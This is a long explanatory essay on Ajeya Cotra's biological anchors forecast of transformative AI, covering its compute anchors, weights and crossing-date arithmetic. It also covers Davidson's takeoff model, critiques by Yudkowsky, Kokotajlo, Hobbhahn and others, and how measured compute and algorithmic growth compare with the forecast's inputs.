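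Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2020 biological anchors forecast, made a simpler estimate of the computation nervous systems have performed over evolutionary history. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists its three inputs. The first neurons appeared about a billion years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. On average, about 10^21 creatures with neurons were alive at any moment. The average creature was about as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. Multiplying the three gives 10^41 FLOP.

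The figure of 10^45 FLOP that some accounts give comes from a different estimate, by Ege Erdil. Erdil started from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, rather than from a count of neurons. At the temperature of outer space, 3 kelvin, Landauer's limit would allow this energy to erase about 10^47 bits a year. Erdil then reduced the figure by about eleven orders of magnitude, because a FLOP takes hundreds of bit erasures, real systems use far more energy than the limit requires, most sunlight does not contribute to evolution, and the Earth's surface is a hundred times hotter than space. That leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

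So 10^41 is an estimate of what nervous systems computed, and 10^45 is closer to a ceiling on what they could have computed with the energy available. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's limit in Erdil's method with the measured efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and with that of the whole body, which gave 2 × 10^40. Both results agree well with Cotra's figure but support it only weakly. Erdil's reductions already imply about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, close to the brain's 5 × 10^13 at Carlsmith's estimate, so the change in efficiency can't explain a drop of more than four orders of magnitude, and other assumptions must matter more.

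Erdil also concluded that the selection effect could raise the total by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10^47. He thought no correction was needed if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the past ten million years.

A total of 10^41 FLOP is about 200 trillion times Grok 4's 5 × 10^26. The formula gives a wait of 20 years if compute grows fivefold a year and 36 years if it grows 2.5-fold. Going from 10^41 to 10^45 would add about 6 years at the faster rate or 10 at the slower one. Neither growth rate could last that long with chips like today's. At the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, 10^41 FLOP would use more than 600 million years of the world's current electricity generation. Nobody plans to rerun evolution, and forecasters mostly use the total as a loose upper limit on what AI might need.

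### Who pays for the environment?

Nuño Sempere and Jennifer Lin both objected to using Cotra's total as an upper limit, because a count of neurons leaves out the environment in which creatures evolved. Natural selection already had an environment, but engineers who repeated the process on computers would have to simulate one.

The compute required depends almost entirely on how detailed the simulation is. Using Sempere's examples, Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running one copy of Minecraft for a billion simulated years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running a global model of the atmosphere for as long would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP. But the blogger Meandering Moose estimated that simulating every relevant molecule would take 10^60 FLOP.

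Most plausible simulations would fall between these. If engineers used as much computation for the environment as for the animals' neurons, the total would only double. Cotra's inputs imply 10^25 FLOP/s for the neurons. The same amount for the environment, spread over the Earth's surface, would give each 10-by-10-metre square about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, enough to run Minecraft about four times over. That might be enough for animals the size of a crow. It would be very crude for the worms, because each square metre would hold about two million of them, leaving 10^4 FLOP/s of simulated environment for each.

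Shulman and Bostrom reply that copying nature is probably not the best way to select for intelligence. An artificial world could select directly for reasoning and leave out weather, digestion and disease, much as theorem-proving programs develop in a world made only of symbols. Such a world would take less computation to simulate, but using it weakens the argument from evolution, because we don't know that a simple artificial world would produce intelligence as the Earth did.

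### The size of the genome

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome would fit in about 750 megabytes. The brain has at least 10^14 synapses, and recording just one bit about each would take more than 10,000 times as much space. So the genome can contain only rules for growing a brain and changing it with experience, not a wiring diagram of an adult brain. Many of its letters also have nothing to do with the brain.

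This suggests that whatever makes people efficient learners is compact. LLaMa-3.1-405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome. A model's weights store what it has learned as well as how it learns, so a fairer comparison is with the code that trains it, which is far smaller than the genome. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 35 million single letters, or roughly 9 megabytes. Deutsch's suggestion that only one idea is missing is based on this kind of comparison.

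Cotra used the genome's size to estimate training compute. According to Epoch AI's summary of the forecast, the estimate assumes a model that uses about as much computation as the brain when it runs but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 750 million. Because the model has so few parameters and training searches much more efficiently than natural selection, the median estimate is about 10^33 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below the total for evolution. The formula for the wait gives 9 years at fivefold annual growth or 16 at 2.5-fold. Cotra gives the genome and evolution estimates equal weight in the forecast.

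Nobody knows how to build such a model. Each of its parameters would have to control millions of operations every second, as a gene does when it shapes billions of cells, whereas a parameter in today's networks takes part in only a handful of operations per token. The genome also relies on a living cell to read it, so 750 megabytes leaves out some of the machinery.

A short rule can still be hard to find. There are far too many 1,000-bit programs to try one by one, and the human genome is six million times longer. Mice also have genomes about the same size as ours but never learn to talk, so genome size alone doesn't determine whether an animal can learn language.

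## How the biological anchors forecast works

The genome and evolution totals are two of six estimates of training compute that Ajeya Cotra combined into one forecast. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is about when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, she specified that transformative AI would make the world economy double every two and a half years, instead of about every 25 as it does now.

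The forecast has four parts:

1. The training compute that a transformative model would have needed with 2020's methods.
2. The rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement.
3. The rate at which compute gets cheaper.
4. The most that anyone will spend on a single training run.

The forecast date is the first year in which the compute that someone can afford reaches the requirement. Estimating the requirement takes up most of the report and accounts for most of the uncertainty. "With 2020's methods" means that researchers would have had two to five years to design the training run, and as much compute as they wanted. Cotra considers a single model that people would copy and run in large numbers, rather than a collection of specialised systems, because the single model's cost is easier to estimate.

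### Three anchors based on the size of the brain

Three of the six estimates use this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, and a language model processes three or four words in that time. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one training example. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples needed to set them.

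For F, Cotra starts from Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s. A transformative model wouldn't need every human ability, so it might need only a tenth of the brain's computation. But engineers' designs are usually worse than nature's, as cameras are bulkier than eyes, and she guessed that the networks of 2020 were about a hundred times less efficient than brains. Together, these two adjustments put her median for F at 10^16 FLOP/s.

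Cotra estimates P, the number of parameters, from F, the FLOP per second needed to run the model. Networks in 2020 used 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran. Running a network 0.1 to 10 times a second should be enough to match human speed, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra chose about 30, which makes P about 3 × 10^14, roughly the number of synapses in a human brain.

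She estimated from earlier training runs that α is about 0.8, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. She illustrated this with a model that can master an unfamiliar video game in an hour. She assumed it runs at 10^11 FLOP/s, between a bee's brain and a mouse's, and has 3 × 10^9 parameters. With K at 1,700, the formula gives 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^10 examples. Each example is an hour of play, so training takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, her figure for 2020, that would have cost $200 million, which she thought explained why nobody had done it.

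### Effective horizon length

H, the quantity Cotra was least sure of, measures how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model's prediction of the next word can be checked immediately. A student might work on a mathematics problem for an hour before checking the answer. In natural selection, the result comes only after an animal has lived and either reproduced or failed to. If each of these counts as one example, the compute per example differs by a factor of tens of millions between the shortest and the longest.

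Cotra's main reason to expect a long horizon is that people learn new skills quickly. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached professional level at the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while a human professional needs a few years. She thought a transformative model would have to learn about as efficiently as people do, and that researchers were unlikely to write such a learning method by hand, so training would have to find it. Evolution selected animals for their ability to learn over whole lifetimes, so judging whether one model learns better than another might take months or years of subjective time.

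Several techniques could shorten the horizon. Human overseers can reward a model soon after it acts, as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth long before they could see the benefit. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and let it string them together. Some skills learned on short tasks also work on long ones, as the rules of arithmetic work for numbers of any length. OpenAI's Dota 2 system beat strong players in games of about 20 minutes, though in training it looked only about two minutes ahead.

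Most real work mixes short and long tasks, and the average task length depends heavily on the mix. Suppose there are ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds (32 years), each ten times longer than the one before. A fraction q of the examples goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next, and so on, and the rest goes to the longest. If q is 0.8, the average example lasts 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it lasts 4.4 years. Nobody knew in 2020 which value was closer to the truth, and the choice changes the training compute by a factor of about 150,000.

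Cotra therefore split the range into three anchors with median horizons of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. With the central values for the other inputs, a 9-hour horizon gives about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Her median is 3 × 10^34, about a seventh of that, because she multiplied whole probability distributions instead of single values. Training on a long horizon would also take a lot of calendar time, because developers can't split a year-long example into pieces that run in parallel. She therefore expected that the model would have to run thousands of steps per second.

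### The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors

Three different figures are cited for the lifetime anchor, which starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in 32 years. Cotra did not think 10^24 was a plausible requirement, since GPT-3 had already been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text and was far from transformative. Newborn brains also contain evolved structure, and human-made objects tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times more energy to manufacture than their natural counterparts. She therefore multiplied the total by about 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", to get 10^27.

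The last adjustment is economic. AlphaStar's training run used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If so little compute were enough, Cotra reasoned, some company would already have built a transformative model. She therefore ruled out any requirement below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27. The reductions shrink towards the top of that range because the argument, though convincing for a million dollars, is weaker for a billion, which a company would have had to risk on an untried method. The adjustment removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28 FLOP.

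The genome anchor uses the formula for the brain-size anchors with 750 million parameters and a horizon of 1 to 32 years. The median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which Epoch AI gives as 10^33. Cotra tested the idea on mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If the genome's size determined the number of examples, training the video-game model would have cost less than $3 million, and she would have expected someone to have done it. She found the anchor more plausible as a guess at how many examples need to be long. In that case the network could have far more parameters and learn most of what it needs from short tasks.

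For evolution, she used the total of 10^41 FLOP without adjusting it, even though she thought engineers could do better. Natural populations are probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and whether an animal reproduces is a noisy test of its abilities. She kept the higher figure partly to allow for computation she might have missed, such as computation in cells before neurons existed. AlphaStar is evidence that the total is too high. She estimated that training it took less computation than the world's nervous systems perform in a second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar would have been only about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

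### Weights

Cotra's weights are her probabilities that each anchor gives roughly the smallest amount of compute that would have been enough in 2020.

| Anchor | How the total arises | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds × 1,000, then the economic adjustment | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | F × H × K × P^α, with H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
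| Genome | Same formula, with P = 7.5 × 10^8 and H from 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | F × H × K × P^α, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | F × H × K × P^α, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds | 10^41 | 10% |
| None is enough | | | 10% |

Cotra began with the long-horizon anchor, which she considered a cautious default because it assumes no shortcuts. She gave an 80 per cent chance that it or something requiring less computation would work, and divided that probability according to how plausible she found each shortcut. The medium horizon got the most weight because she thought techniques like human feedback could shorten a horizon of months by a factor of a few hundred. Epoch AI's summary of the report swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.

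The last 10 per cent covers the possibility that even evolution's total is too low, perhaps because training would get stuck however much compute it had. Cotra thought 25 per cent would also be defensible, but 50 per cent would not. She assumed that if evolution's total is too low, transformative AI would not arrive this century, so the forecast can't rise above 90 per cent by 2100.

Cotra told Filan that the weights are the most subjective part of the forecast and had drawn most of the criticism she received. Some people told her that the lifetime anchor would work, and others that nothing using less compute than evolution would. She had also tried weighting every anchor equally, which changed the probability of transformative AI within five or ten years but barely moved the median date. The combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

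### From a requirement to a year

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute requirement each year. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers had a standard test for image classifiers and could work directly on reducing the compute they needed. She assumed the requirement would halve every two to three and a half years. She also capped the total reduction at between 100-fold for the lifetime anchor and 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

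Cotra assumes that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling about a millionfold. She also assumes that spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years until it reaches 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. She based that ceiling on what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

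The last column of the next table is a rough calculation from these inputs. It uses only each anchor's median, and every trend continues at a constant rate until it reaches its limit.

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction | Median becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 2035 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2042 |
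| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2063 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | after 2100 |

Adding up the weights in date order gives a 25 per cent chance by 2035, 65 per cent by 2044 and 80 per cent by 2100. Cotra's full calculation gives later dates for the middle of the range because her trends slow gradually as they approach their limits and she used the whole spread of each anchor. Epoch AI summarises her results as a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. After trying other inputs, she judged that a reasonable person's median could be as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

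In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, Cotra warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". Two years later, in August 2022, she moved her own median to about 2040, according to a comparison of forecasts by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. She had come to think short-horizon training was more likely to be enough. She had also lowered her bar for transformative AI, because an AI that could automate AI research might transform the world without matching people at everything else.

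### The crossing date

The three trends combine into a single quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms since 2020

The crossing date is the first year when effective compute reaches R, the training compute that 2020's methods would have needed. The wait is again log(R/E) / log(g), where E is now the starting level of effective compute and g is its yearly growth factor.

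Suppose that R is 10^35 FLOP, a little above the median for the medium horizon, and that E is AlphaStar's 10^23. The gap is 12 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains log₁₀(3.6), or 0.556, orders of magnitude each year. Closing the gap takes 12 / 0.556, or about 21.6 years, which puts the crossing date around 2042. Cotra's inputs for the medium horizon imply a similar growth rate, averaging about 3.4-fold a year between 2020 and 2040. At the roughly tenfold annual growth of recent years, the gap would close in 12 years.

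At 3.6-fold growth, each order of magnitude of error in R moves the date by 1.8 years. An error in the brain's speed moves it further because the speed enters the formula twice. If the brain performs 10^16 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, F and P both rise tenfold. The number of examples then rises about sixfold, so R rises about 63-fold and the date moves by a little over three years. Carlsmith's range for the brain extends two orders of magnitude on either side of his central estimate, so the date is uncertain by about six and a half years in each direction even if everything else in the formula is right.

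An error in the estimated compute requirement shifts the forecast by more years once growth slows. On Cotra's inputs, spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042, when algorithms for the medium horizon have also reached their limit. From then on, effective compute grows only about 1.36-fold a year, as chips get cheaper and the economy expands, so an order of magnitude takes seven and a half years. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which would be less than 13 years at the earlier, faster rate but is 28 years in the table.

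The argument from universal computation implies only that R is finite, since a search through all possible programs would eventually reach one with the brain's abilities. R could be as large as 10^120, like Shannon's exhaustive search of chess. Reaching that would take about 174 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, and nobody expects such growth to last that long. With Cotra's ceilings, effective compute never comes near 10^120, so it might never reach R even though R is finite.

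The forecast date falls in this century because of evidence about brains, evolution, past training runs and prices, not because of the in-principle argument. Cotra reserved 10 per cent of her probability for requirements above all her anchors, but someone who fully accepts the in-principle argument could put 90 per cent there.

### Bounding the date

Transformative AI might arrive later than the date when a training run becomes affordable, because developers also need data, suitable training environments and time to fix unreliable models, and governments might restrict the work. It might also arrive earlier, because several specialised systems might transform the economy before a single model could. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancel out at the median. She expected the forecast to overstate the probability of transformative AI within the next few years, when researchers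 would have little time to develop the methods, and to understate the probability that it would arrive by a given date in the second half of the century, when they would probably have found a cheaper route.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and so is not a neutral judge of its work, defends the forecast on similar grounds. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still finds the method useful because it limits how late transformative AI is likely to be. If one known route would work with a certain amount of compute, the most efficient route can't need more than that. People may find a route that needs much less, but once they can afford the brute-force method, it is hard to explain why transformative AI would still not exist.

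*Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky), a summary for general readers, describes the forecast as more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive. Karnofsky considers the evolution anchor very conservative, and thinks Cotra's treatment of long tasks is also too conservative. For example, a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can repeat that short task to produce an essay, which looks like a long task. He gives the forecast probability of transformative AI as more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2055 and about 80 per cent by 2100, slightly different from the figures in Epoch AI's summary.

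The upper bound is less firm than it sounds. Evolution's total leaves out the environment, and it bounds the requirement only if training at that scale would work. Even a firm bound on R gives a latest date only if compute keeps growing, and on Cotra's inputs the median evolution estimate is still out of reach in 2100. The argument for a bound therefore depends mainly on the neural-network anchors, which leave open whether today's style of training can produce human abilities with enough scaling. Karnofsky grants that it might not, but notes that researchers would have decades to find whatever was missing.

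The forecast gives weaker grounds for ruling out early dates. Its lower end depends on the economic adjustment and on Cotra's doubts about the lifetime anchor, and neither shows that there is no method that needs little compute. A bound was still enough for Open Philanthropy's main purpose. Cotra told Filan that the most important question for its grants was whether transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was plausible, with a probability in the tens of per cent. If it was, funding work with the companies and researchers of the day made sense. If it was at least 40 years away, slower projects would have made more sense, such as educating the people whose children might build such systems.

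Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thought that the framework mattered more than its numbers. Commenting on *Draft report on AI timelines*, he wrote that the framework doesn't assume that compute is the bottleneck. Someone who thinks data is scarcer can raise the compute requirement, or assume it falls more slowly, and use the same calculation. This flexibility makes the framework useful for finding out why two people disagree about a date. But it also lets the framework produce almost any date, so the forecast's reliability depends on the inputs.

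### When AI speeds up the research

Cotra's trends depend only on the date, so algorithms improve at the same rate whether or not AI systems help design them. Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, also from Open Philanthropy, removes that assumption. In its model, AI automates a growing share of tasks as effective compute rises. Some of these tasks are in chip design and AI research, so automation makes hardware and algorithms improve faster. This raises effective compute further, which lets AI automate more tasks. Investment grows too, because AI that does more work earns more money.

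The report pays special attention to the period between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that getting from the first to the second takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute. That would take about seven years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold every year, but with feedback his median was about three. In the simplified example, the first eight orders of magnitude would still take 14.4 years, so if the last four took three years, the total would fall from 21.6 years to 17.4.

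Davidson's median date for full automation was about 2043, nine years earlier than Cotra's original median. Feedback from AI speeding up research does little to offset a large underestimate of R, because it becomes strong only when AI is doing much of the research. If R is five orders of magnitude higher than expected, most of the delay comes before AI can help with the research.

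## The critics of biological anchors and the forecast's record

Most of the best-known critics of Cotra's forecast thought its median of about 2050 was too late. Some rejected the idea of estimating AI's compute requirement from biology, while others accepted her framework but disputed its numbers. Six years of data now provide evidence about the numbers and, to a lesser degree, about the idea.

### Twenty watts and the size of the Moon

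Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that how much one needs doesn't tell us how much the other needs. He compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see the mistake because they know roughly how neurons and chips use energy. They don't know how a brain or a future AGI turns computation into thought, and Yudkowsky expects that if they did, they would find comparing their computation just as silly.

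He also cites Moravec's 1988 prediction that human-level AI would arrive by about 2010, because supercomputers would by then match Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 10^13 operations per second. Supercomputers passed that speed before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

*Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander's review of the dispute, parodies the method with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when ships will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so he assumes a spaceship must be as long as the Moon is wide, which he believes is about 350 kilometres (a tenth of the real width). The longest ship of 1858 is about 200 metres long and ship lengths double every 18 years, so he predicts that spaceships will arrive in 2052.

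Karnofsky replied, in a passage Alexander quotes, that he would gladly forecast from power consumption if the evidence for it were as good as the evidence for computation. AI would have to improve systematically as it used more power, and start succeeding at tasks like vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. There would also have to be no better measure. Computation met the equivalent conditions by 2021, whereas building longer ships had never brought anyone nearer to space.

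This makes the disagreement partly testable, because Yudkowsky doubted that the trend would last. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stall "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-3 with larger networks of the same general type, though they also changed the training, so this was not quite the test he described. The outcome supports Karnofsky's view that compute is a good measure of progress, but it is much weaker evidence that the brain's computation is a good estimate of how much transformative AI will need.

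### A cheaper route than the brain's

Yudkowsky also thinks he knows the direction of the error, because he is confident that people could build a mind as capable as a human one that uses fewer operations per second than a brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can do at most about 100 sequential steps in half a second. A chip can do a billion in the same time. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parts working at once, but the reverse isn't always true.

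His other reason is that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computation. This is weaker evidence, because a brain could waste energy on each operation without doing more operations than it needs.

If Yudkowsky is right, biology-based estimates of the computation needed for AGI are predictably too high. In about 2006, someone told him that AGI must be far off because evolution had taken 10^43 operations. He dismissed the argument because rerunning evolution appeals mainly to people who have no idea how to design a mind, and any insight at all would reduce the computation needed. He thinks estimates based on brain-sized training runs have the same flaw. Researchers look for methods that need less computation, and over thirty years they would probably find one that Cotra could not have described in 2020.

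Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three and a half years. Yudkowsky checked this assumption against the past. If algorithms had improved at that rate since 2006, they would have become about 50 times more efficient by 2021. A programmer using 2006 methods with 50 times the compute could then have matched anything AI did in 2021, which Yudkowsky thought was plainly false.

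Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped Cotra with her report, compared old and new chess programs, and Alexander reproduces his findings. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost. But no realistic amount of hardware would bring the 1995 software up to the 2015 standard.

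So the compute that a new algorithm saves depends on the level of play. The saving may be a modest factor at a level the old program could already reach, but it has no finite value at a level the old program could never reach. This is a problem for Cotra's framework, which defines the requirement R as the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020's methods. If those methods could never have produced it, R has no finite value, even though methods from 2030 might produce it with little compute.

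Yudkowsky's last complaint was that Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050, which fit the writer Charles Platt's joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Matthew Barnett checked the joke against a collection of past forecasts. His trend line through all of them implied that a forecast made in 2020 would put strong AI more than thirty years away. When he dropped every date after 2100, the median forecast was 25 years away. That is close enough to thirty to raise suspicion about a thirty-year forecast, but it doesn't identify a mistake in it.

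A forecast that fits the pattern can still be right. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg both predicted around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, using Moravec's method of comparing computer speed with the brain's. Moravec himself had by then moved his date from 2010 to 2040.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive, though many people give it as a reason to expect AGI late. He argues the same about the facts that brains learn from little data, use several chemical signals, and are not fully understood.

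He argues that the human brain would look exactly as it does now even if AGI needed only a simple neural network ten times the brain's size. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances. Natural selection would therefore favour an intricate, efficient brain even if a crude, wasteful design could do the same work. We should expect the brain to be intricate whether AGI is easy or hard to build.

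Kokotajlo's analogy is flight. In the 1890s, nobody knew how buzzards soared without flapping, and engineers could not match birds' efficiency or control in the air, yet the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Kokotajlo had an assistant collect data on old engines and found that their power-to-weight ratio had improved for decades, and that flight came at about the time this ratio matched that of bird muscle. He thinks the brothers flew first because of their insight and experiments, but that engine progress determined the decade in which someone would fly.

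Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence and would like someone to check other inventions with a model in nature. One well-chosen case doesn't show much, and when hardware reached the biological figure in Moravec's forecast for 2010, human-level AI did not follow. The comparison with the brain is also unclear. By Carlsmith's central estimate, training runs had by 2024 used more computation than a brain performs in a human lifetime, but even LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 1/250 as many parameters as a brain has synapses.

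Kokotajlo accepts that a better argument from the brain's abilities is possible. It would have to show that AI needs some particular ability and that researchers won't find a way to supply it soon after they have enough compute. His example is learning from little data. An AI that learned slowly might be useless for running a company, because its skills would be out of date by the time it had them and it would make expensive mistakes along the way. The argument would also have to show that decades of work had failed to fix this and that larger networks would not fix it. He would find the argument persuasive if its claims were true, but he made up the supporting claims for illustration and doubts some of them.

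Models have since proved new theorems without learning as efficiently as people do. Whether one could run a company that way remains open.

### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Kokotajlo's main disagreement with Cotra was about R. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021) illustrates it with a thought experiment in which every computer magically becomes a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory to match, but researchers still have only the ideas of their time. A project the size of AlphaStar now gets 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23. Kokotajlo asks whether someone would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020.

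He describes five projects that the extra compute would allow:

- A network the size of a human brain trains on 30,000 video games, spending as long on each as AlphaStar spent on StarCraft.
- A language model with 10^17 parameters learns from the world's text, audio and video. Copies of it then split up large tasks among themselves.
- Programmers rerun evolution in a virtual world. They would have to do it a million times more efficiently than nature did, to fit Cotra's 10^41 FLOP into the budget.
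- Engineers simulate their designs in a million times more detail, while a program tries out thousands of variations.
- Researchers simulate a roughly brain-like network of neurons for a year, change it slightly and repeat. At about 10^25 FLOP a year, the budget covers ten billion attempts.

Kokotajlo gave a 90 per cent chance that something in this world would be transformative, though his own intuition was 99 per cent before he allowed for other people's doubts. Cotra's distribution gave roughly 50 per cent for the same amount of compute. He calculated that raising her figure to 80 per cent would bring her median forward by about ten years, to around 2040.

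The list is a set of guesses, and it offers no further argument to a reader who doesn't share his astonishment at them. It does give people with different timelines something specific to argue about. Grok 4's training run in 2025 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year after 2020, that run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020's methods, so developers had about six of the fairy's twelve orders of magnitude. What they have built most resembles the second project. It hasn't transformed the economy by Cotra's definition, but that doesn't settle what all twelve orders of magnitude would make possible.

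### Fixed numbers

The blogger Nostalgebraist thought that the forecast mostly restated Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing. If compute keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, people will eventually be able to afford any finite amount of it, including enough to rerun evolution. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander replies that every forecast assumes some background conditions, and that even if chips kept getting cheaper, Cotra still had to work out how long that would take.

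The objection is stronger for late dates than for early ones. Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, which accounts for only about a fifth of 3.6-fold annual growth, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest comes from higher spending and better algorithms. But her median of 2052 falls after spending and algorithms have reached their limits, when nearly all further growth comes from falling chip prices.

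Nostalgebraist also thought Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. She had written that algorithmic progress was the component she had "spent the least time thinking about", though he praised her for saying so.

*Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn, now of the safety organisation Apollo Research, keeps Cotra's model and changes its inputs. He expected the compute requirement to halve every 1.3 to 1.6 years. Cotra had assumed that running a transformative model would take ten times the brain's FLOP/s. Hobbhahn thought a third of the brain's would be enough, partly because people learn under limits on energy and data that machines don't share. He cut the weight on the evolution anchor from 10 per cent to 3 and on the genome anchor from 10 per cent to 1. His median was 2036.

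He also found the model overconfident, because Cotra used a whole distribution for R but single values for how fast algorithms improve and how fast compute gets cheaper. In the simplified sum, with 12 orders of magnitude to go, growth of 3.6-fold a year gives 2042 and growth of 10.7-fold gives 2032. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would give each date a 50% chance, and fixing the rate at 3.6 would leave out the earlier date.

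Alexander ran his own sensitivity test in 2022. He put more weight on the lifetime anchor, let algorithms improve faster, slowed the fall in chip prices, and cut the ceiling on spending to 0.1 per cent of GDP. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. The test made the forecast look more stable than it was, because the first two changes made the date earlier and the last two made it later, so their effects partly cancelled.

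Hobbhahn's estimate of algorithmic progress was still too slow. The measured rate implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, while even his most aggressive scenario assumed a year or a little more. His one argument for a later date was that chips would improve more slowly, which he withdrew after accounting for the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips use. He has since moved his median to 2030 or earlier. He has also erred in the other direction by once giving a substantial probability to AI being able to automate most current jobs before 2026.

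### Crox's report card

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in Davidson's model, which builds on Cotra's, with Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025 and its projections based on companies' plans. Most of his findings apply to Cotra's model too. The table gives yearly growth as Alexander reports it. The forecast for physical compute follows from the other two forecast figures.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Measured |
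|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training run | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute, the product of the two | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The forecast growth of effective compute and the measured growth of physical compute are both 3.6 by coincidence. Epoch AI's fivefold growth for frontier language models, which the earlier waits were based on, is higher than 3.6 because Crox's figure covers a different set of data and plans.

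Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of compute, although few people in 2020 expected companies to spend billions on data centres for AI. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament did much worse. GPT-4's training that year cost more than they had predicted for the largest run of 2024. Cotra and Davidson did not account for longer training runs, which have also contributed to the growth in training compute.

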